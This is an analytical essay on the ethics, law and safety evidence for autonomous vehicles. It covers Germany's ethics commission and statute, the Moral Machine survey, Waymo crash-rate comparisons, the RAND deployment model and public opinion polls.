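In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of 14 people, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. It puts prevention first. Manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, for example by limiting where the cars drive or giving them better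 brakes. For the crashes that remain, the main rules are:

- The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- It must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

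Even the rule about property has difficult cases. A car that hits a road tanker to spare a pedestrian may cause an oil spill that hurts many more people. The commission knew this and adopted the rule anyway, because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most crashes.

The rule on offsetting is harder to follow, because it seems to forbid counting victims and then partly allow it. The commission relied on a 2006 judgment about hijacked aircraft, in which the Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. But the commission thought programming a car might be different, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be.

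In one hypothetical case, a car is about to hit three people but could steer into one person instead. If the four had drawn lots for their places, a rule that steers the car towards the smaller group would have cut each person's risk of death from 75% to 25%. All four would therefore have had a reason to accept the rule beforehand. The commission compared such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

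The commission set the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally. Real traffic probably does not meet this condition, because people's places in it are not random. Cyclists often ride alone while bus passengers travel together, so a rule that always protected the larger group would shift risk onto cyclists. The commission refused to let a car kill one person to save several. Its members could not agree on what the car should do when all the possible victims are already in danger, and they asked for more research.

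They also explained why a programmer cannot simply copy what courts say about human drivers. Under German law, a driver acts unlawfully by killing one person to save several, but a court may find afterwards that the driver was not to blame. The court can look at everything that happened, whereas the programmer has to decide in advance.

### What entered the statute

The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The crash rules became law four years later, in the Autonomous Driving Act. The government's bill, published as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires every autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot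 avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life "the highest priority". If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

A 2022 ordinance, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, added that if the car can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not protect those people less than the occupants. Some lawyers call this the Mercedes rule because a Mercedes representative had suggested that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

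| The commission's rule | What the law did with it |
|---|---|
| People before property and animals | Adopted, with human life at the top |
| No distinction by age, sex or condition | Adopted |
| No offsetting of victims | Left out |
| Programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | Only a general duty to reduce harm |
| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | A weaker rule that occupants do not come first |

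The law therefore does not settle whether a car should hit one person instead of three. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the law does not forbid counting them, and the duty to reduce harm may even favour it. But a program that counts people would also have to respect the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, which many German lawyers read as a ban on offsetting lives against one another. The government said a general rule was more suitable than detailed ones because nobody can list every dilemma in advance.

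Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, discussed its rules in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The rules take one such decision away from programmers by banning the ranking of people by age, but still leave them to decide how the number of people at risk should count.

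### Law and personal preference

In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni say they think lawmakers and car owners can supply nearly all the ethics a car needs. They say society has already made some moral choices about driving collectively. For example, a car must stop at a stop sign, so neither the car nor its owner needs to deliberate about whether that is right. Society leaves the other choices, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker or pay more for cleaner fuel, to individuals.

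They propose an *ethics bot* for the second group. This program infers its owner's values from their past behaviour and instructs the car accordingly. If the owner buys recycled paper and gives money to an environmental charity, the bot might have the car turn off its engine at stops. Their working example is the Nest thermostat, which observes a household for a week and then sets the temperature to suit it. They prefer the bot to a long menu of settings because studies of pensions and organ donation show that most people keep the default they are given.

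The bot works only where the law leaves a choice, so it cannot tell the car to speed past a school. It also does not reason about right and wrong. Etzioni and Etzioni argue that society has judged the remaining choices not to be significantly harmful. That is plausible for hitchhikers and fuel, but much less plausible for another of their examples, in which the bot decides how much room to give pedestrians beyond the legal minimum. In that case the owner's preference changes the risk to pedestrians, who have no say in it.

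It is also unclear whose values the bot should follow in a robotaxi, since a company owns the car and the passengers keep changing. Etzioni and Etzioni concede that machines that replaced humans and truly acted on their own would need to make moral decisions. They gave Google's car without a steering wheel as an example of such a machine, and wanted machines to remain partners of humans instead. Their case for doing without machine ethics is therefore weakest for the vehicles that now carry passengers without a driver.

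### Asking the public

Another way to settle the rules would be to ask people what they want. Edmond Awad and colleagues did this with the Moral Machine, an online survey published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors were given 13 scenarios per session and chose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

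People in most places preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength across three large clusters of countries. In the "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for the young was much weaker. In the "Southern" cluster, which included much of Latin America, people cared less about putting humans before pets. People in countries with a weaker rule of law were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

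German law matches the respondents' preferences about animals but not about age. That difference doesn't show that the law is wrong. Respondents also tended to spare people of high status over homeless people, and hardly anyone would want a parliament to enact that preference. Laws against discrimination exist partly to protect people whom the majority values less, so legislators cannot decide whether to keep them by surveying what the majority prefers.

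The survey also has more ordinary weaknesses as a guide to law. Its respondents chose to take part and were disproportionately young men. They had to pick which group to save, with no option to treat everyone equally, and they were told exactly who would die, which no real car can predict with certainty. People's preferences also change when they are the passenger. Etzioni and Etzioni describe an experiment by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which most participants wanted driverless cars to save the greater number but preferred a car that protected its passenger when they were riding in it.

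Still, lawmakers have a practical reason to read such surveys. If a rule offends most of the public, people may refuse to ride in the cars or press for a ban. Awad and his colleagues intended their results mainly to help lawmakers anticipate these reactions, and did not propose to turn them into law by vote.

### How ordinary driving divides risk

Dilemmas of the kind in the survey are very rare. Etzioni and Etzioni cite a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. At that rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would be involved in one death about every 7,600 years, and in most fatal crashes nobody has a choice between victims. But the same car may pass a cyclist several times a day, each time dividing a small risk between the cyclist and its own passenger.

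Suppose a robotaxi overtakes a cyclist on a two-way road. If it passes close, it may hit the cyclist if they wobble. If it moves further out, it is more likely to hit an oncoming car. The figures below are invented and give the number of serious injuries per 100 million passes. A fleet of 10,000 cars would make that many passes in about eleven months if each car passed 30 cyclists a day.

| Passing distance | Cyclists injured | Passengers injured | Total |
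|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 metre | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| 1.5 metres | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 2.0 metres | 6 | 18 | 24 |

A distance of 1.5 metres causes the fewest injuries, but cyclists suffer three quarters of them. A regulator might prefer 2 metres because cyclists have no bodywork or airbag and gain nothing from the taxi ride. That choice would prevent nine injuries to cyclists and cause thirteen more to passengers, so the regulator would be treating an injury to a cyclist as at least 1.4 times as bad as one to a passenger. A company that chose 1 metre to please its customers would prevent three injuries to passengers and cause 25 more to cyclists, which implies that an injury to a passenger is more than eight times as bad as one to a cyclist.

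Each of these settings would appear in the software as a distance in metres, not as a moral decision. Someone watching a single pass would not notice that the car favoured its passenger, because the difference appears only in the injury figures for the whole fleet.

The car could also wait behind the cyclist for a clearer stretch of road. If waiting an extra three seconds halved both risks at 1.5 metres, it would prevent ten serious injuries per 100 million passes and delay passengers by a total of about 83,000 hours, or 8,300 hours for each injury prevented. Legislatures make the same kind of trade between time and safety when they set speed limits, without calling it a moral dilemma.

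Lawmakers already make some of these choices. Since 2020 Germany's traffic code has required motorists to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in town and 2 metres outside it. The rules in Verkehrslexikon add limits for autonomous vehicles. A car that has to give way must normally stay more than three seconds from a collision with whoever has priority, so it may not pull out in front of a cyclist approaching at 18 km/h unless the cyclist is more than 15 metres away. A shuttle with standing passengers may not normally accelerate by more than 2.4 metres per second squared. If that limit covers braking, as it seems to, the shuttle needs about 14 metres to stop from 30 km/h, while a car braking hard needs about 4. The ordinance lets the shuttle exceed the limit when the danger requires it, because braking gently to protect standing passengers could endanger a pedestrian in front.

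Legal minimums also limit an ethics bot's choices. In town it could not choose 1 metre, but it could still choose between 1.5 and 2 metres. On the invented figures, a cyclist would face two and a half times the risk if the taxi's passenger was selfish. This is a good reason for lawmakers to fix the distance, or at least to keep passengers from choosing it.

### Whether the rule-following car is an AMA

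Whether such a car is an artificial moral agent (AMA) depends on what counts as making a moral judgment. On a narrow reading, a machine makes one only if it works out for itself which considerations matter and how much. A car that always leaves a 1.5-metre gap is not an AMA on this reading, because the legislature made the judgment and the car only measures the distance. In Moor's terms, the car stays at Level 2.

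The narrow reading of "moral judgment" is better, because the broad one counts traffic lights as AMAs and so is no use to a lawmaker who wants to keep AMAs off the road. On the broad reading, a machine makes a moral judgment whenever it resolves a conflict between people's interests without anyone approving the result. A driverless car does this, but so does a traffic light, since its timer divides delay and danger between drivers and pedestrians and no official approves each change from red to green.

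A more flexible car is harder to classify. Suppose the law fixed only the relative weight of an injury to a cyclist, and the car calculated the best passing distance each time from the width of the road, the wind and the cyclist's steadiness. Formosa and Ryan would probably call this car an explicit ethical agent, but people would still have made the contestable judgment, and the car would only estimate risks. A legislature could exclude even this car by requiring fixed passing distances, but cars would then give a wobbling child no more room than a steady adult.

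The German statute is compatible with either design. Engineers could use a fixed order of priority, such as people, then animals, then objects, to meet its requirement to consider the importance of different interests. The commission's rules fit the simpler design better, because the commission rejected the idea that a technical system could replace a responsible driver's moral judgment.

### When the rule is silent or two rules conflict

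In Germany, the technical supervisor decides when a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The Bundestag paper gives the example of a traffic light stuck on red. But the car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the supervisor tells it to use the oncoming lane to pass a crashed vehicle and this would endanger a cyclist, the car must refuse and put itself in a safe state, which is the only way it can overrule the supervisor.

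The law deals with some gaps by restricting where the car may go. For instance, if a car cannot follow the traffic rules at a level crossing without barriers, the authorities can leave that crossing out of its approved operating area. Legislators also caught some omissions before the cars were on the road. According to a later Bundestag paper, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked in March 2021 for a clause about police officers' signals. The 2022 ordinance requires cars to recognise these signals.

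Sudden emergencies can still happen in a smaller operating area, and the government's notes on the bill state that the car must handle these itself. The ordinance requires it to avoid a collision if it can do so by braking, or by a swerve that endangers nobody. That clause does not specify how certain the car must be that the next lane is empty, so engineers still have to choose the threshold.

In the commission's example, a car on a mountain road comes upon several children playing in its path and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. The commission held that nobody may oblige the person in the car to die for others. It also held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. If the children count as uninvolved, these principles conflict, because the first protects the occupant and the second protects the children. The ordinance forbids the car to put its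 occupant first but does not require it to put the children first.

Etzioni and Etzioni would let the car choose at random in such cases and have no-fault insurance compensate anyone harmed. A random choice respects the ban on ranking people by personal characteristics. But if the car must hit either three people or one, choosing at random kills two on average, while a rule to spare the larger group kills one. People who accept the commission's argument about unknown victims therefore have a reason to reject random choice, at least where the rule would not always endanger the same kind of road user.

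People can still change the rule after seeing what the car does. The commission wanted a public agency to study crashes involving automated vehicles and draw lessons from them. The German act requires owners to store data on accidents and near misses, and the vehicle authority may collect the data to monitor safety. Near misses are especially useful because they can show regulators where a rule is missing before anyone has been hurt.

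## The lives saved or lost by restricting autonomy

When a ban keeps driverless cars off the road, most people who would have ridden in them travel in cars with human drivers instead. Crashes on American roads kill about 39,000 people a year. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, a ban will lead to more deaths, and so will a rule requiring human monitors if it makes robotaxi companies leave a city.

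The most serious objection to avoiding artificial moral agents (AMAs) on the roads is that restricting autonomous vehicles could lead to more deaths, and it has supporters outside the industry. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complained that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but quietly accept human drivers' record. Zipper (2026), in a sceptical article for Bloomberg CityLab, spelled out the enthusiasts' implication that regulators who hinder the cars are in effect killing people.

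To test the objection, researchers need the cars' crash counts and the miles they have driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies release little or nothing, so nearly all the evidence is about Waymo.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

The best independent comparison of autonomous vehicles with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. In their July preprint, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) first had to make the crash records comparable. Until 2025, federal rules made companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. But human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police.

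The three researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 and counted every "maybe" against the cars. Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, where the driverless Waymos did not yet run.

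Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a difference of 68%. The results for particular kinds of crash were less certain:

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with humans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Causing injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
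| Running into the car in front | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Hitting a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The last two rows are based on four crashes, too few to show whether the cars are safer for people outside them. Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where average human drivers would have had about 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65.

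Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. With so few crashes, chance can shift the percentage considerably, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo's staff developed these methods in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into 11 types and reports no type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

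Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from newer cars. However, Waymo conducted the study jointly with the insurer Swiss Re.

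*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. If a company's cars are especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, those crashes will make up a smaller share of its total than they do for human drivers. The results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot show whether the cars crash less often overall.

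### Choosing the right benchmark

Even the IIHS study relies on Waymo for mileage data and crash descriptions. Companies must report crashes by law, and regulators can investigate suspicious gaps, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it includes an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Without that correction it would be about 4.6, still more than three times the IIHS figure. Waymo also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland.

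Waymo's approach probably describes the streets better, but it relies on more modelling. Its cars do well on either benchmark. In San Francisco, they had 90% fewer injury crashes by Waymo's figures and 76% fewer by the IIHS figures. The IIHS figures also show 76% fewer crashes of all kinds in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

Other criticisms apply to both comparisons:

- **Easy conditions.** In the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), experts warn that the data reflect limited operating conditions. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities had almost no snow.
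- **Empty cars.** Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, so fewer people could be hurt. This cannot explain most of the difference, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.
- **Crashes without contact.** Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data omit untouched vehicles too. That is consistent, but it would hide a danger if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than people do. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* includes a case of two vehicles that collided while passing a Waymo stopped on a freeway.
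- **Bad drivers in the average.** The human figures include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

The fair benchmark for robotaxis depends on how their riders would travel under a ban. If they would drive themselves, the average for all human drivers, including drunk drivers, is fair. If they would take taxis, the comparison should be with taxi drivers, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data on them. A legislature could also make human driving safer by requiring alcohol locks or speed limiters, which would reduce the advantage of allowing robotaxis.

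None of these criticisms seems large enough to reverse the result for Waymo. But Waymo's record doesn't justify allowing every company's driverless cars. Cruise, the General Motors company that stopped running driverless cars in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, but nobody could calculate a crash rate without its mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said that current data collection was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. A law could let companies operate driverless cars only if they publish their mileage.

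The IIHS study also could not show whether a milder restriction, requiring a human monitor in the car, would prevent more crashes, because Waymo's published mileage covers only cars without a human driver.

### Counting deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) explained that fatal crashes are so rare per mile that even a dangerous car can go a long way without one.

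Suppose a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance that it drives *N* miles without a death is e^(−*rN*), which is about 5% when *rN* equals 3. So if nobody has died in *N* miles, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 / *N*

A fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than American drivers were in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove this by test-driving before they released the cars, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades.

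Waymo's fleet had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. At more than 4 million miles a week, it must have passed 275 million in July. By then, two people had died in crashes involving its cars, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and a third died in Dallas in August. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of the crashes.

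Each death raises the number of miles required. With three deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes about 7.75, which raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 710 million. At the same weekly pace, Waymo would reach that in 2028 if nobody else died.

Leaving out the deaths that were not Waymo's fault would be wrong unless the human figure also left out blameless drivers. The figure of 1.09 is also slightly unfair to Waymo. When two ordinary cars collide and one person dies, statisticians divide that death by the miles of both cars, but when one of the cars is a Waymo, they divide it by Waymo's miles alone.

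A fairer method counts how often each kind of car is involved in a fatal crash. Human drivers in the IIHS data had 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about 6 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while Waymo had 2. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have 2 or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. The result is encouraging but falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the benchmark covers a slightly different period and set of cities.

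Small improvements would take far longer to prove. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the 2013 human rate, it would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the human one. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 24 years.

Simulation is quicker. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulation itself, and a simulation leaves out any mistakes by the software that its designers failed to model.

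If lawmakers ban autonomous cars until there is proof that the cars kill fewer people, the ban will therefore prevent anyone from gathering that proof. Serious injuries are a more practical test, because they are common enough to measure within a few years.

### The cost of waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, estimated how waiting for safer autonomous vehicles would affect the number of road deaths. Their report, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, models 500 scenarios for how the cars might arrive, spread and improve. It compares allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

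The policy of deploying autonomous vehicles early nearly always saved more lives. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, the difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Most of this difference came from an assumption that cars improve faster once they are on the road, so deploying them early makes them very safe sooner.

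Experience since then supports that assumption only weakly. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS data fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on 16 crashes and the mix of cities changed. An earlier IIHS study had already found a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers for the same programme in 2017. Waymo has kept about the same advantage while moving to harder streets, which is an achievement, but not the steady improvement assumed in the model.

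The model also assumed widespread use, which has not happened. Four million miles a week is about 210 million a year, or 0.006% of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Early deployment also saves lives only if the cars stay on the road. Uber and Cruise each ended its programme after a crash that badly hurt or killed a pedestrian.

The choice in the model also differs from the one lawmakers now face with Waymo, because the evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are much more than 10% safer. Lawmakers could still have to decide whether to admit a car that is only 10% safer if a newer company offers a less capable one.

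Banning Waymo at its current size would do fairly little harm. When it was driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or 46 a year. Human drivers covering the same distance would be in four or five fatal crashes a year, based on IIHS figures, so a ban could add at most about that many.

The potential loss of life is much larger. Suppose driverless cars covered a tenth of American mileage, or 330 billion miles a year. At the present rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about 4,000 people would die over that distance with human drivers. If driverless cars halved the rate, they would save about 2,000 lives a year. A ban that delayed this growth by a few months would do limited harm, but one that kept investors away for ten years might lead to thousands more deaths.

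### What crash rates leave out

Crash rates miss some dangerous driving. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus in January 2026 after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. Nobody was hurt, so the incident does not affect the injury rate.

They also miss harm to people who were never near the car. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes, and that such delays rarely enter federal data. *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* (Thubron) reports that groups of Waymos sat still at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

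Without a count of these delays, nobody can subtract their harm from the lives saved. But Waymo's estimate implies that the delays would have to seriously harm about 46 patients a year to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely from the cases reported so far, though a citywide failure could block many ambulances in one night, and an annual average would be a poor guide to that risk.

More traffic could also reduce the benefit, since robotaxis drive empty between trips. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause more crashes than it prevents. Its case is stronger for trips that replace a human-driven car. If its cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. This calculation doesn't apply to passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus,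 because buses are already very safe.

Crash data also leave out access for disabled people, a benefit raised in the Minneapolis debate, and none of the safety studies measures it. A driverless car has no driver who might refuse a passenger with a service animal, but it also has no one to help a passenger into the seat or fold a wheelchair. The benefit therefore depends on the passenger's needs and on whether the company runs accessible vehicles.

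Lost work is easier to compare with the safety figures. Suppose a city's 10,000 rideshare drivers each drive 25,000 miles a year. On Waymo's figures, replacing them all with robotaxis would prevent about 50 serious-injury crashes a year, or fewer if professional drivers are safer than average. People would disagree about whether that justifies the loss of 10,000 jobs. A city that accepts the trade can support the drivers with money or retraining, but it has no comparable way to compensate someone who dies in a preventable crash. This is a reason to protect livelihoods by means other than keeping robotaxis out.

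### Civilian harm from autonomous weapons

For weapons, no public data show whether autonomy reduces or increases civilian harm. Individual cases are known, such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but no army publishes how many attacks its weapons have made without human approval and how many civilians died in them.

The number of strikes is probably not the main obstacle to comparing people with machines, because civilian deaths are much more common per strike than road deaths are per mile. Suppose people wrongly killed a civilian in 10% of strikes and a machine did so in 5%. Researchers would need only about 430 comparable strikes by each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 300 strikes caused no wrongful deaths, that would show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1%.

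Researchers lack the records to compare civilian deaths from autonomous weapons with those from weapons aimed by soldiers. Armies classify their strike data, and an investigator who examines the wreckage usually cannot tell whether a person or a program picked the target. The warring sides often disagree about whether the dead were civilians. Even with full records, the strikes might not be comparable. An army would probably use autonomous weapons first against ships or radar stations far from any town and leave the difficult targets to soldiers, so the autonomous weapons would look safer than they were.

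Both sides have drawn conclusions from this lack of evidence. Arkin wanted a moratorium until researchers knew more, Anderson and Waxman feared that a ban would prevent the use of more precise weapons, and Wallach put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use autonomous weapons.

Wallach has the better argument. Waymo has its record because cities let its cars onto their streets before anyone could be sure they were safe, which put other road users at some risk. But those people could also ride in the cars or benefit from safer traffic, and their own governments could withdraw permission. Foreign civilians put at risk by autonomous weapons get no such benefits, and their governments can't withdraw permission. Armies can still gather some evidence without endangering civilians, for example by testing weapons on a range against unmanned targets, with dummies standing in for bystanders.

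Even good evidence about individual strikes would not be enough to estimate the total effect on civilian deaths, which also depends on the number of strikes. If an autonomous weapon halved the civilian deaths per strike, but its low cost led an army to make three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. The same calculation favours robotaxis, because driving would have to increase fivefold to cancel their safety advantage.

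Governments could collect much of the missing evidence. For every attack, an army could record whether a person had approved the target, how the weapon classified it, and what investigators later found there. American road regulators obtained similar records by ordering car companies to report their vehicles' crashes. No international body has ordered armies to report this information.

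## How experience changes public and regulatory pressure

Crash and casualty figures change the law only if the public and regulators respond to them. Driverless trains have been in use for much longer than driverless cars, so trains provide the longest record of how people respond.

London Underground first tested self-driving trains in April 1964. Rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers doubted the safety claims, so London Transport kept human drivers to take the trains through stations, as Allen and colleagues recount. By 2006, computers also drove Central line trains through stations, but a driver still sat in the cab. Planners in Paris claimed that the only remaining problems with driverless trains were political.

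Allen and colleagues predicted that a good safety record would overcome some of this resistance, but they were sure that most passengers would still prefer human judgment in some crises, including a few that raised ethical questions.

Their first prediction has held up for trains. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that American drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways over those years but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. Automated trains usually run on closed tracks, the kind of envelopment Robbins wanted for cars, and passengers have had decades to get used to them. The trains' good record evidently did not make people trust self-driving cars.

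### How safe people want the cars to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu tried to measure how good a self-driving car's safety record would have to be for people to accept it. They asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risk from human drivers, and others the risk from self-driving cars. For each kind of vehicle, the researchers worked out how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk became more frequent, then compared the risks that equal shares of people accepted.

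Survey respondents accepted self-driving cars as readily as ordinary ones only if the self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% less risk. Waymo's cars would meet that standard by the company's own figure of 82% fewer injury crashes, but not by the IIHS figure of 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. Neither figure is close to the 99% reduction that half the respondents wanted.

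The result also weakens RAND's case for allowing cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers, because the public might force them off the road before they improved. However, people may demand more safety in a survey than they do when they need a taxi. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, and probably few of its passengers have checked whether it meets the standard people ask for in surveys.

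### Opinion over time

AAA, the American motoring federation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The figures below come from Gajanan's *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (2017), *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, Self Drive News' *AAA survey shows increasing apprehension toward fully self driving vehicles* and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

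| Year of AAA's report | Drivers who were afraid |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 78% |
| 2017 | 78% |
| 2018 | 63% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of autonomous vehicles in AAA's surveys has fallen since 2016, but not steadily. It rose between the 2018 and 2019 reports, after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and AAA blamed the rise on highly publicised accidents. It rose again, by 13 percentage points, in 2023. Cruise's serious crash that October cannot explain this increase, because AAA had published the survey months earlier. Fear was slightly lower in the first survey after the crash.

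Other polls show less sign of growing trust. Gallup found in October 2025 that 58% of Americans thought roads would be safest if humans drove all or most of the vehicles. According to the Miami Herald, the share who thought driverless cars would be safest fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected such cars to become common soon rose from 19% to 31%. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal, 78% chose the one with a human driver and 9% the driverless one.

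Waymo built most of its safety record during these years, so the record alone has not persuaded the general public. But most Americans have never used the service.

### Riders and non-riders

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Of the people who had already taken a driverless ride, 40% felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea of another, while only 5% of everyone else felt that way about a first ride.

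A larger survey from the same winter found a similar gap. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala polled 8,567 adults and also counted people who were "somewhat comfortable". About 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders.

Riding in autonomous cars probably makes people trust them somewhat more, but people who already trusted the cars were also more likely to ride in them. Riders are disproportionately young, male, well paid and highly educated, and most of these groups are more comfortable with the cars anyway. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to question the same people before and after their first ride, or offer free rides to people chosen at random.

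Even if riding caused the whole difference in comfort, national opinion would shift slowly. About 7% of adults in the second survey had ridden in a driverless car, and 25% of all adults would be comfortable riding alone. If three times as many people had ridden, and the new riders became as comfortable as the existing ones, the share comfortable riding alone would rise only to about 32%.

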